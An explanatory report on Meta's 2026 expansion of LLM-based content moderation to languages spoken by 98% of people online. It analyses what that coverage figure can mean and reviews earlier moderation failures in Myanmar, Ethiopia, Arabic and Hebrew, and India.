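# Meta's expansion of AI moderation to languages spoken by 98% of people online

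## What did Meta announce in March 2026?

On 19 March 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would hand more of its content moderation to new AI systems. Content moderation means deciding which posts, ads and accounts break a platform's rules, and acting on those that do. Meta (2026) wrote that the new systems can do this "in languages spoken by 98% of people online", compared with earlier coverage of around 80 languages. The company also said it would rely less on the outside vendors that supply human reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one such vendor and describes the new tools as built on large language models (LLMs). These are general models that are trained on large amounts of text and can apply a written rule to a case.

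Meta had moderated with AI for years before this, so the announcement is hard to judge without knowing what the older machinery did.

### From upload to appeal

Software now reviews Facebook content before staff do, but the company started out with hardly any automation. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes an early system in which users reported what they thought inappropriate, and staff reviewed each item and removed it if it broke the rules.

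A man in northern Ghana might write a Facebook post in Dagbani, mixed with some English, that compares an ethnic group in his district to rats. Meta's Community Standards, its published rules for Facebook and Instagram, prohibit this kind of dehumanizing speech as Hateful Conduct, so the post should be removed.

When he posts it, according to Meta, software checks it against the Community Standards. The usual tool has been a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score whether a post breaks one particular rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a second system that chooses whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a person. Suppose, for illustration, that the second system deletes anything that scores above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer.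 If the Dagbani post scores 0.97, it is deleted, perhaps before anyone has read it. If it scores 0.8, it waits for a reviewer, and if it scores 0.3, it stays up and nobody at Meta looks at it unless a user complains. The software can also act on a post because it matches, or very nearly matches, one that already broke the rules.

Most enforcement, such as removing a post or disabling an account, begins with proactive detection, in which software finds a violation before any user reports it. Meta's *How technology detects violations* put the share at more than 90% for most kinds of violation in 2023. The Oversight Board (2024), a body of outside experts that rules on disputes over Meta's moderation, also wrote that machines now make most moderation decisions. The 90% is a share of the content Meta acted on, so it excludes posts that neither the software nor any user flagged. This exclusion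 matters a good deal for languages in which the software is weak.

If the post scores in the middle band, it goes to human review. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer works through a queue of posts and can pass hard cases to specialists. Meta orders the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, rather than by when it arrived. A vicious post with two hundred readers may therefore wait behind a milder one with two million. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that sends each post to someone with the right subject and language expertise. For this post, that means someone who reads Dagbani, if Meta has such a person. Meta's *Detecting violations* gives a total of over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages. That is presumably the source of the "around 80" in the March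 announcement, though Meta did not explain what its earlier "coverage" counted.

The reviewer's decision determines what happens to the post and also becomes a training example for the classifier. Meta says its technology improves this way, over thousands and then millions of decisions. This implies, though Meta does not say so, that a language with few reviewers produces few training examples, so its classifiers improve slowly.

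Readers can also report the post. Meta's software handles some reports without human review, and may take no action. If Meta does take the post down, its author can appeal the decision.

Leaving the post up is under-enforcement. If the author had instead quoted the insult to condemn it, removing his post would be over-enforcement. Two ratios measure these errors: precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, and recall, the share of all violating content that the system found. If 1,000 posts in some language break a rule in a given week, and Meta removes 500 posts, of which 450 broke the rule, precision is 90% and recall is 45%. Requiring a higher score before removing a post usually raises precision and lowers recall, which is roughly the trade Meta made in January 2025.

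### The January 2025 change

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's filters, which had scanned for any violation of its policies, would now focus on illegal and "high-severity" violations. For lesser ones, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, which quotes the statement, points out that Meta was planning to use more generative AI while cutting back other kinds of automation.

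Meta's stated reason was over-enforcement. In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The company switched off automated systems that made mistakes too often while it worked on them. It raised thresholds on others, and in some cases it required several layers of review before a removal. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer wrong removals anyway, and noted that proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. In Meta's defence, its own estimates of prevalence (the share of content views that were of violating content) stayed roughly level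 for most rules.

Meta's January 2025 enforcement change very probably applied worldwide, though this is least certain for the EU. Accounts from the time conflict, partly because Meta announced several things at once. According to a one-line caption in Euronews' *Do Meta's announcements run counter to the European regulation on digital services?* (2025), the new American moderation rules would not apply in the EU, but the caption may have confused the enforcement change with the decision to end outside fact-checking. MLex, a news service on regulation, listed "less moderation overall" among the "worldwide changes" that Meta was discussing with European regulators. Later evidence supports MLex. In April 2025 the Oversight Board described the January changes as "being rolled out globally" in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, and asked Meta to assess whether less automated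 detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries in or near a crisis. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) limits the end of outside fact-checking to the United States but puts no such limit on the enforcement change.

Meta made an exception for countries in conflict or crisis, where it may keep proactive detection on by default for some rules, including Hateful Conduct. It did so in Libya. Since this is an exception, Meta presumably treats much hateful conduct as "less severe" the rest of the time. The Dagbani post was in a district with no declared crisis, so Meta might now take no action on it until a reader reported it, regardless of how well the software handles Dagbani.

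### Trials of language models

Meta was testing LLMs while it turned off some of its older automation. In its first-quarter report, in May 2025, Meta described training them on its Community Standards to help determine whether content broke the rules. Early tests suggested that they could do better than the existing models, and in "select policy areas" they were beginning to do better than people. Meta had also given them one live task, removing posts from reviewers' queues when the model was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. A mistake in this task leads to under-enforcement, because a post that breaks the rules leaves the queue without a reviewer seeing it.

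Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published in December, described a test in which the latest LLMs were better than both the existing automation and human review at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta said it would move to the new models "over the next few years" and use less human review wherever the models could cover the work. The general direction was therefore public three months before the March announcement, which added the 98% figure for language coverage, the cut in vendors and more test results.

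### What Meta promised in March

The announcement changed who or what applies the Community Standards, but not the standards themselves. Meta said it would deploy the new systems across its apps over the next few years, each one only after it had consistently performed better than current methods. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a companion page of the same date, sets a stricter condition. A system must do better "in all of our tests", which compare its decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. Meta was already beginning to deploy the systems, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), also published on 19 March.

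This condition is sensible for English or Spanish, but it is harder to know what it requires for Dagbani. Meta did not specify whether a system has to meet it in each language or only on average, and an average over all posts would mostly reflect the most widely used languages. If Meta has no experienced reviewers in a language, it has no in-house decisions to measure the system against. Where current methods barely work, a system can outperform them and still be poor.

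As the systems take over, Meta will rely less on vendors and put more into its own systems and staff. It said machines are better suited to repetitive review of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing about half of all content review by June.

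People still make the decisions that Meta considers the most complex and consequential, such as appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to law enforcement. Meta's examples don't include appeals over a single post. The man in Ghana can still make one, but Meta left open whether a person would answer it. In the same announcement, Meta launched a support chatbot, the Meta AI support assistant, which can take reports of bad content and show people their options for appeal. Meta was rolling it out in every language that Facebook and Instagram support for help topics, which is a separate claim from the 98%.

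### The test results

Meta backed the announcement with results from what it called early tests:

- **Scams:** the AI found and dealt with 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, none of which any review team had caught before.
- **Impersonation:** user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- **Adult sexual solicitation:** the AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams, and the rate of mistakes fell by more than 60%.
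- **Account takeover:** in one case the AI noticed a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer.
- **Scam ads:** the AI spotted a fake sporting goods shop from a real logo, oddly low prices and a suspicious web address. After a broader test it cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

These results are encouraging, but most lack the context needed to judge their size. Meta did not give the total number of login scams from which the 5,000 came. It removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 435,000 a day, but this gives only a rough sense of scale because an ad is different from an attempt to steal a password. Meta reported that the AI finds twice as many violating solicitation posts as reviewers, but not what share either finds. The AI could be finding two in ten where reviewers found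 one, or eight in ten where they found four. Meta also did not define a "mistake", so that figure could measure wrong removals as a share of all removals or of everything checked. The 7% is the least striking figure but perhaps the most informative, since it measures what people actually saw.

In November 2026 Meta gave more modest averages, saying that its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta was responding to employees who had told the *Guardian* that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English.

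Meta did not break down any of the March results by language, but right after listing them it claimed that the systems can do "all of this" in languages spoken by 98% of people online. That is quite believable for some of the tasks. A login from an unusual place followed by a password change looks much the same whether the account holder writes in Dagbani or Danish, and a stolen logo next to an implausible price can be spotted with little reading. Detecting sexual solicitation depends more on language, because people who sell sex online use euphemisms that a model has to recognize. Hateful conduct, which depends almost entirely on wording, is not among the listed tasks.

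Meta claimed that the systems can adapt to cultural nuance, including slang, emoji meanings and code words that are specific to one region and change quickly. The example on the companion page is again the sporting goods shop, which was a good detection but didn't involve slang.

Meta also promised that the systems can "increase capacity in any language based on need". Software has an advantage here, because a model needs only more computing power. Adding capacity in Dagbani used to mean finding, hiring and training people who read it, and in a sudden outbreak of violence there may be no time for that. But capacity is the number of posts a system can get through, so a model that misreads Dagbani will make more mistakes if its capacity increases. Taken literally, "any language" is also a bigger promise than the 98%, which is a share of people online and could be reached with a small fraction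 of the world's languages.

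## How many languages do 98% of people online speak?

Covering 98% of people online could take about a hundred languages or more than eight hundred, depending on how one counts people who speak more than one language. Meta has not explained how it counted. Neither the announcement nor its companion page, where Meta wrote that the new systems "cover" these languages, includes a list or a total, and Meta does not appear to have published either since. Meta's August 2026 human rights report listed as a risk that some languages and dialects may be harder to moderate than others. Its response to that risk was a set of speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, including 500 low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled examples to train models on. These models turn speech into text, but judging whether the text breaks a rule is a separate step.

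The number of people outside the 98% is easier to work out than the number of languages. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, estimated in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) that 6 billion people were online. Two percent of that is 120 million people, about the population of Japan. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) puts the total at 6.15 billion for October 2026, which raises the 2% to 123 million.

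### Speakers and people

*Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025), by the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet, has the most detailed public figures. The observatory, a research group, takes the number of speakers of each language in each country from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and multiplies it by the share of people online in that country, mostly from ITU data. Chinese accounts for 17.6% of connected speakers, English for 15.5% and Spanish for 6.6%, and the shares soon become very small.

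The observatory's archived 2022 edition of *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* has totals for a longer list of languages. The table below builds on it.

| Largest languages | Share of connected speakers | People online who speak at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | at least 46% |
| 30 | 77% | at least 68% |
| 50 | 82–83% (estimate) | at least 74% |
| 80 | 86–88% (estimate) | at least 79% |
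| 150 | 90–92% (estimate) | at least 85% |
| 300 | 93% (estimate) | at least 90% |
| 329 | 94% | at least 91% |

The observatory published no totals for 50, 80, 150 or 300 languages, so the estimates assume that shares decline smoothly after the 30th language, which has 0.33%. The ranges come from trying a slower and a faster decline. The estimates are also approximate because the observatory gives its own figures a margin of 20% either way. It ranks languages by web content, so its top 30 may omit a few languages with more speakers than some it includes.

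The middle column counts the speakers of each language, so someone who speaks both Dagbani and English is counted twice. Pimienta (2022), in *Resource*, gives totals of 10.4 billion speakers and 7.2 billion people, or 1.43 languages per person. If the same ratio holds online, it can be used to calculate the minimum share of people that a set of languages reaches. About 14% of the speaker count falls outside the largest 80 languages, which is 0.2 languages per person. The 80 languages would therefore miss at most a fifth of people, if every speaker in that 14% is a different person who speaks none of the 80, and would miss no one if all of them also speak one of the 80.

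The real number is probably much closer to the best case, because people who learn another language tend to learn a widely spoken one. English has 3.6 times as many total speakers as native speakers, and Swahili has 4.4 times as many.

Google and YouTube have made claims similar to Meta's. CNN (2016) reported that Google Translate had reached 103 languages, enough for 99% of the online population. According to YouTube's *Press room* (2017), its 76 languages covered 95%. Linear interpolation between these figures gives about 96 languages for 98%. The figures are the companies' own estimates and are a decade old, but they fit the most natural reading of Meta's claim, which counts a person if the system handles at least one language they speak.

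The number is much higher under a stricter count, in which the system has to handle every language each person speaks. The observatory's 2022 data covers the 329 languages with over a million native speakers, and together they account for only 93.6% of connected speakers. A language with one million speakers, half of them online, would add less than 0.01%, so reaching 98% would take roughly 500 more languages of that size, and most of the remaining languages are smaller. Counting only mother tongues would probably require hundreds of languages too, because it excludes the second-language speakers who make up so much of the total for English or French.

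### The language someone posts in

Moderation depends on the language people post in. Suppose 90 out of 100 users speak a large language, but 30 of those 90 post in a smaller one. A system that handles only the large language would cover a language that 90% of users speak but only 60% post in. The man in northern Ghana who mixes English into his Dagbani posts could be counted in Meta's 98% because he speaks English, whether or not the system can read Dagbani.

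Fiji's supervisor of elections estimated that half of the country's Facebook users wrote in English and half in Fijian (Fick and Dave, 2019, *Facebook's flood of languages leaves it struggling to monitor content*). Many of those who write in Fijian presumably also know English. A count of speakers could therefore suggest that an English-only system covers nearly everyone in Fiji, even though it would miss what half of the country's Facebook users write.

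There is some evidence that people prefer the smaller language when they have the choice. Pimienta cites surveys in which internet users prefer their mother tongue, then a second language. The European Commission's *Embracing linguistic diversity in the digital age* (2025) reports that 59% of web users in six European countries prefer content in their favoured language for browsing, usually their native one. That concerns what people read, and they may write in a different language. Someone in Ghana might write to relatives in Dagbani and comment on a football page in English.

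Only the platforms have good data on what people write. Culliford and Heath (2021) reported in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* that Facebook's users posted in more than 160 languages. If Meta knows how its posts divide among those languages, it could publish the share of posts, or of views, in languages the new systems handle, which would be more useful than the 98% figure.

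"People online" is also a flawed base for the percentage because it includes people in China, which blocks Facebook and Instagram. The observatory counted about 1.02 billion Chinese speakers online there in 2022, so covering Chinese raises Meta's percentage much more than it extends the reach of its moderation. If the 120 million people left out all live elsewhere, they make up about 2.4% of the online population outside China, slightly more than the 2% implied by Meta's figure.

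### What the earlier 80 languages may have reached

YouTube estimates that 76 languages cover 95% of people online. By that measure, the 80 or so languages Meta covered earlier could already have reached 95% or 96%, and an increase to 98% would add two or three percentage points, or between 120 and 180 million people. By the observatory's count of speakers, the largest 80 languages account for 86–88%, so the increase to 98% would be much larger, but Meta's 98% may not measure the same thing as the observatory's figures.

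Both figures assume that Meta's 80 languages were the 80 most widely spoken, and they probably weren't. Facebook told Culliford and Heath that it decided where to deploy AI based on market size and the risks in the country. A language with few speakers in a rich country could rank above a more widely spoken one in a poor country on market size.

Meta called the new coverage "far beyond" the old. Going from 80 languages to 96 would hardly fit that description, so its list may well be longer. But if the list includes several hundred languages, Meta should be able to claim more than 99% by Google's way of counting. So either the list is fairly short or Meta counts more strictly than Google did. Stricter counting would be good news for speakers of small languages. Meta could show which explanation is right by publishing the list.

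The languages near the 98% cutoff can only be inferred. If reaching 98% takes about a hundred languages, those near the cutoff are probably similar to the last ones Google added to reach 103. According to VentureBeat, these include Kyrgyz, Pashto, Shona, Sindhi and Xhosa. Luganda, a major language of Uganda that Facebook did not officially support in 2019, might also be close. If it takes several hundred, the cutoff probably falls among languages with around a million native speakers. The observatory added a batch of these in 2024, including Krio in Sierra Leone, Sango in the Central African Republic, Efik in Nigeria, Tok Pisin in Papua New Guinea and Rakhine in Myanmar. The same batch included Basque and Irish, but they have far more digital text than Sango, and Meta's systems are probably more likely to handle them.

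Google's last 13 languages also included Hawaiian, Corsican and Scots Gaelic, which have very few speakers, so Google can't have chosen its list by number of speakers alone. It said the 13 would help a combined 120 million people (coincidentally the same number as Meta's missing 2%), and a handful of the larger languages must account for nearly all of them. Adding Sindhi raises the percentage far more than adding Hawaiian, though each adds one language to the count.

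A gap of 2% can also be large for one part of the world. The observatory's 2022 data include 138 African languages, which together account for 5.2% of connected speakers. A company could leave out dozens of the smaller ones and lose less than one percentage point of coverage. The observatory probably overstates their share because it assumes that everyone in a country is equally likely to be online. It assigns Dagbani speakers the same rate of internet use as people in Accra, Ghana's capital, where access is presumably better. Pimienta acknowledges that this assumption rules out comparisons between languages within a country and hardly works for languages with few speakers.

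The percentage will also change over time. ITU estimated that the online population grew by more than 240 million in 2025, twice the number of people in the 2% that Meta's expansion leaves out. According to DataReportal, most of the 2.17 billion people still offline live in Southern Asia and Africa. Many of them speak Hindi, Bengali or another widely spoken language, but others do not, so the same list of languages could cover a smaller share of people online in a few years.

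### What "coverage" has meant at Meta

So far, "covering" a language has meant that a system handles it in some way. The language counts Meta has published over the years measure quite different things. In the table, "over" means that Meta used "more than" or "over".

| What the number counts | 2019 | 2021–22 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and prompts | 111 | over 110 | |
| Translations of the Community Standards | 41 | about 55, with 79 planned | |
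| Languages that reviewers read | about 50 | over 70, or over 50 | over 80 |
| Languages with hate-speech detection | about 30 | over 50 | |
| Languages that some AI model accepts | | over 100, then 200 | over 1,600 |

The 2019 figures are from Fick and Dave, and most of the 2021 figures are from Culliford and Heath. A language often counts as supported by one measure but not by another. In 2019 Facebook had reviewers for Somali and Oromo but had not translated its rules into either. Amharic speakers had menus in Amharic but got the rules in English. Fick and Dave estimated that at least 652 million people spoke a language that Facebook supported but had not translated its rules into. Another 230 million or more spoke one of 31 widely used languages with no official support.

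Users can learn from translated rules what Meta prohibits and decide whether to report a post, but the rules do not detect violations. Reviewers who read a language can judge posts in it if there are enough of them. Facebook declined to tell Culliford and Heath whether it required a minimum number of moderators for each language, so a single reviewer might have been enough to put a language on the list. Meta notes that reviewers anywhere can handle adult nudity because it does not require proficiency in the language, so a language with no reviewers still has some moderation.

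Counting languages is harder still because each classifier deals with a particular rule, so a language can be covered for one rule but not another. In 2019 Facebook could detect hate speech in about 30 languages but terrorist propaganda in only 19. It added a hate-speech classifier for Hindi in 2018 and one for Bengali in 2020, but didn't add classifiers for violence and incitement in those languages until 2021. A proper account would show which rules are covered in each language, and Meta has never published one.

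In the loosest sense, covering a language means that a model accepts text in it. In December 2021 Meta announced Few-Shot Learner, a system that could learn to spot a new type of harmful content from few labelled examples, or even none. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) describes it as recently deployed and usable in more than 100 languages. Seven months later, Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages in *New AI Model Translates 200 Languages, Making Technology Accessible to More People* (2022). By Google's measure, each model already accepted the languages of about 98% of people online, or more. If coverage means only this, Meta had already reached the figure at least three years before March 2026.

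This makes the "previous coverage of around 80 languages" puzzling, because Meta had deployed a moderation system for more than 100 languages over four years earlier. The 80 must therefore leave out some languages that Meta's systems accepted. The best candidate is still the languages that Meta's reviewers read, but the 80 could also refer to translations of the rules. In 2021 Facebook planned to have its Community Standards in 59 languages by the end of that year and in another 20 by the end of 2022, for a total of 79. The number could also come from classifiers, which covered more than 50 languages for hate speech by 2021 and may have kept expanding.

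Coinis' *Meta AI Content Enforcement* (2026), an article from an advertising technology company, attributes the 80 languages to human review teams and older AI systems. That may be right, but Meta wrote only of "our previous coverage" and did not mention reviewers in that sentence. If the 80 counts languages that reviewers read, and the 98% is based on languages in which a model accepts text, then Meta's comparison exaggerates the progress, because reading a language well enough to apply a rule is much harder than accepting text in it.

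Even Meta's count of its reviewers' languages has varied. Facebook told Reuters in October 2021 that native speakers were reviewing content in more than 70 languages, but three months later a page about its review teams put the figure at over 50 (Meta, 2022). The lower figure may be an old number that was left in when the page was updated. Digital Watch's undated session summary, *WS #164 Strengthening content moderation through expert input*, reports a Meta representative as saying that the company's "content moderation efforts" cover more than 70 languages, a phrase that could mean people, software or both.

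### Dialects, mixed posts and spelling

Even a full list of languages would not show which dialects are covered, because very different dialects can be counted as one language. The observatory treats Arabic as one language with 366 million speakers, and Chinese and Malay as one each. People in Morocco and Yemen may both write Arabic, but their everyday speech differs enough that one may not understand the other, and social media posts often resemble speech. An internal Facebook document that Culliford and Heath quote describes Yemeni, Libyan and Gulf dialects as missing or very scarce among the company's Arabic reviewers, although Arabic would still have counted as a language with reviewers.

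The observatory's 2022 data include 8.4 million Arabic speakers online in Yemen, several times the number of native speakers of many languages it lists separately. If Meta counted Yemeni Arabic as a separate language, its list would grow by one, and the percentage of people online it covers might fall.

Kurdish is a simpler example of the same problem. CNN's report on Google Translate lists "Kurdish" among the new languages, while VentureBeat's lists "Kurdish (Kurmanji)". Kurmanji is one of the two main varieties of Kurdish and is usually written in Latin letters. Speakers of the other, Sorani, generally use a form of the Arabic script, and Google's addition would have been of little use to them. Anyone working from CNN's list would have counted Sorani speakers as covered.

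People who speak a language the same way may write it differently. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, because that is the keyboard they have or are used to, and spell words as they sound. The usual word for "no" might appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". A system trained on Hindi in its standard Devanagari script may do much worse on this kind of text, but both count as one language on the list. Arabic also has an informal spelling in Latin letters, with numerals for the sounds those letters lack.

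Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one post, creates another problem because counting posts by language means assigning each post to one. Assigning a single language can cause large errors, according to Pimienta. W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, assigns one language to each home page, and it found that 63.7% of web content was in English and 1.3% in Chinese. The observatory's indirect method put both at around 20%. Pimienta attributes most of the gap to multilingual sites counted as English, and some of it to English words, such as "copyright", that cause the software to misidentify a page's language.

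Facebook posts are much shorter than web pages, so a few words can change which language software detects. If a post from northern Ghana mixes Dagbani and English, and software labels it English because a third of its words are English, Meta's figures include it as a post in a well-covered language, even though the Dagbani part might contain an insult comparing an ethnic group to rats.

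## How were smaller languages moderated before, and what went wrong?

For years Meta moderated many smaller languages with a few reviewers and little or no automated detection, and it often added more only after a crisis. It regularly publishes reviewer numbers by language only for the EU, so most of the evidence about other languages comes from leaked documents, interviews with reviewers, and assessments Meta paid for after something had gone wrong.

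When Meta has little capacity to moderate a language, it can both leave harmful posts up and remove acceptable ones. If a language has no classifier, a hateful post stays up at least until a user reports it, and if the language has only two reviewers, the report may sit in the queue for days. Wrongful removals tend to happen when Meta has some software or reviewers for a language but they misread posts.

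### Myanmar

An estimated 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook in 2018, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Reuters reported that year that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015.

Facebook's software didn't find much either. Facebook detected only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017 before a user reported it, according to the company's own figures in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018). Users had to report the other 87%, at a time when the army was driving the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. More than 700,000 fled. User reports are a poor safeguard against hatred of a minority, because many of the people who see such a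 post may agree with it, and the people it targets may never see it.

Part of the problem was how Burmese text was encoded. Computers store text as numbers, and most of the world uses Unicode, a standard that gives each character its own number. Most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, which numbers Burmese characters differently. Two posts could look identical but be stored as different numbers, so a classifier trained on one encoding would mostly fail on the other. Warofka wrote that this made automated detection and user reports harder, and meant less support for Myanmar's languages other than Burmese. Those include Rakhine, the main language of the state the Rohingya fled.

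The United Nations set up a fact-finding mission on the violence. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from a network of digital rights groups, quotes the UN as saying that Facebook played a "determining role" in spreading hate against the Rohingya. That finding does not establish how much of the violence, most of it by the army, would have happened anyway. In its 2018 report, the mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said the extent to which posts had led to real-world violence still needed an independent investigation.

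Facebook paid the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR interviewed 60 people there, along with Facebook employees. It concluded that before 2018 the company wasn't doing enough to stop people from using Facebook to stir up division and incite violence, and Facebook agreed. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* attributes the incitement to a minority of users. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment anodyne and suggested that news outlets had read it as a confession partly because of the note introducing it.

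Facebook's failure to moderate is well established, then, since the company admitted it. Nobody has established how many people better moderation would have saved.

By November 2018 Facebook had 99 native speakers reviewing content from Myanmar, up from two but still only about one for every 200,000 users. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech and found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% three quarters earlier. Users still had to report the other 24,000 or so, and these figures exclude hate speech that neither users nor software found. The share rose while most people in Myanmar were still using the Zawgyi font encoding, which suggests that the shortage of staff and effort had mattered more than the technical obstacles.

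Facebook had a similar shortage in Sri Lanka in 2018, when anti-Muslim riots killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. It had "only two resource persons" for Sinhala, the majority language, according to a consultancy it hired to investigate. APC writes that local groups had reported inflammatory posts with little result. Facebook apologized for its role in the riots two years later.

### Ethiopia

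Facebook was no better prepared to detect hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray, which began in November 2020. The main languages of the conflict were Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. Culliford and Heath reported from internal documents that Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo in 2020. In October 2021, almost a year into the war, the company told them it had since added detection in both languages.

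Reviewers for these languages worked in Nairobi for Sama, a California contractor. Hellerstein reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) that Sama did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Meta does not appear to have published how many of its reviewers read each Ethiopian language. More than 180 moderators lost their jobs when Sama gave up the contract in January 2023, which roughly indicates the size of a hub that served much of the continent.

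The best-known allegation of harm is the subject of a lawsuit in Kenya. One claimant is Abrham Meareg, whose father, Meareg Amare Abrha, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. According to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025), the father was murdered in 2021 after his home address was published. The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reports the son's allegation that threatening posts on Facebook preceded the murder. The other claimants are Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher, and the Katiba Institute itself, a Kenyan legal organization.

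The petitioners filed their case in December 2022. They blame Meta for leaving violent posts up and for an algorithm that recommended them, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). They also argue that Meta discriminates on grounds of race and ethnic or social origin by treating Facebook users in some other countries better than those in Africa. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, as allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* reports.

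Meta asked the court to throw the case out, arguing that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya. According to Mwananchi's *Blow to Meta as court allows petition by Ethiopians to proceed*, Meta also argued that its terms of service require people to bring complaints in Delaware. On 3 April 2025, Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected these arguments because the case was about the effect on human rights. Capital FM (2025) describes the ruling as giving Kenyan courts jurisdiction over violations by moderators based in Kenya. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) reports that the judge sent the case to the Chief Justice to appoint a larger bench, and that Meta asked for permission to appeal.

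The ruling settled only whether a Kenyan court could hear the case, not whether Meta broke the law or whether the posts led to Meareg Amare's death. Evidence that Facebook lacked an Amharic classifier would help the petitioners show that moderation was poor, but they would presumably also have to show that Meta could have removed these posts in time and that doing so would have made a difference.

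Reviewers told Elswah, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), that Meta had moved its moderation from Kenya to Ghana, though the company had not confirmed this. If the moderators' location matters as much as Capital FM's account implies, such a move may make similar cases harder to bring in Kenya.

### Arabic and Hebrew

In May 2021, fighting between Israel and Hamas led to a surge of posts in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta later commissioned BSR to review how Facebook had handled them. BSR reported in 2022 that Facebook had under-enforced its rules in Hebrew and over-enforced them in Arabic, which made it harder for Palestinians to describe what was happening to them.

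The difference came partly from automated detection. Facebook had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Software could catch a threat in Arabic within seconds, while an equally bad one in Hebrew stayed up until someone reported it. The classifier would also flag some harmless Arabic posts, an error Hebrew posts weren't exposed to.

Reviewers could have corrected some of these errors, but Facebook sent Arabic posts to people who did not read the dialect. Someone from Morocco might have had to judge a post full of Palestinian slang. Meta does not appear to have published how many Arabic or Hebrew reviewers it had at the time. BSR considered the resulting bias unintentional. Meta responded by building a Hebrew classifier and said it would look at ways to match Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect.

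Hebrew is unusual among under-served languages because most of its speakers live in a rich country with good internet access. Even so, Facebook had no Hebrew classifier, and the gap mattered more because it had one for Arabic, the language on the other side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

Meta's rules themselves caused some of the over-enforcement in Arabic. In 2024 Meta disclosed that "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", had led to more removals than any other word on its platforms. Meta took the word as praise, so it banned using it near the name of any person or group on its list of dangerous individuals and organizations. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Arabic speakers use the word in many contexts and often don't mean it as praise. A news report could therefore break the rule by using the word as a dead man's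 title and naming the listed group he belonged to. After Meta carried out most of the board's recommendations, the daily number of posts that contained the word and got over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.

This matters for the expansion to languages spoken by 98% of people online because a classifier that read Arabic perfectly would have removed as many of these posts, or perhaps more, if it followed the old rule. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports another source of bias. A former Meta employee said the company had built its list of dangerous individuals and organizations from American, British and European government lists, and had taken on their biases as well.

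Complaints about Arabic moderation continued after BSR's report, especially during the war in Gaza, but the evidence for some of them is weaker. A Moroccan influencer told Elswah that Instagram stories mentioning Palestine barely reached 1,000 views, compared with the usual 20,000. Many creators attributed such drops to shadowbanning, in which a platform hides posts without telling the author. They may be right, but view counts alone can't show whether the platform hid the posts or followers lost interest.

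### India

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents. In one, staff wrote that much anti-Muslim content in India was never flagged or acted on because the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, even though the two languages have hundreds of millions of speakers between them.

By 2020 Facebook had hate-speech classifiers for both languages, but the staff may have meant the classifiers for violence and incitement, which Facebook added only in 2021. A classifier can also be in use and still detect very little. Meta also does not appear to have published the number of reviewers for each Indian language.

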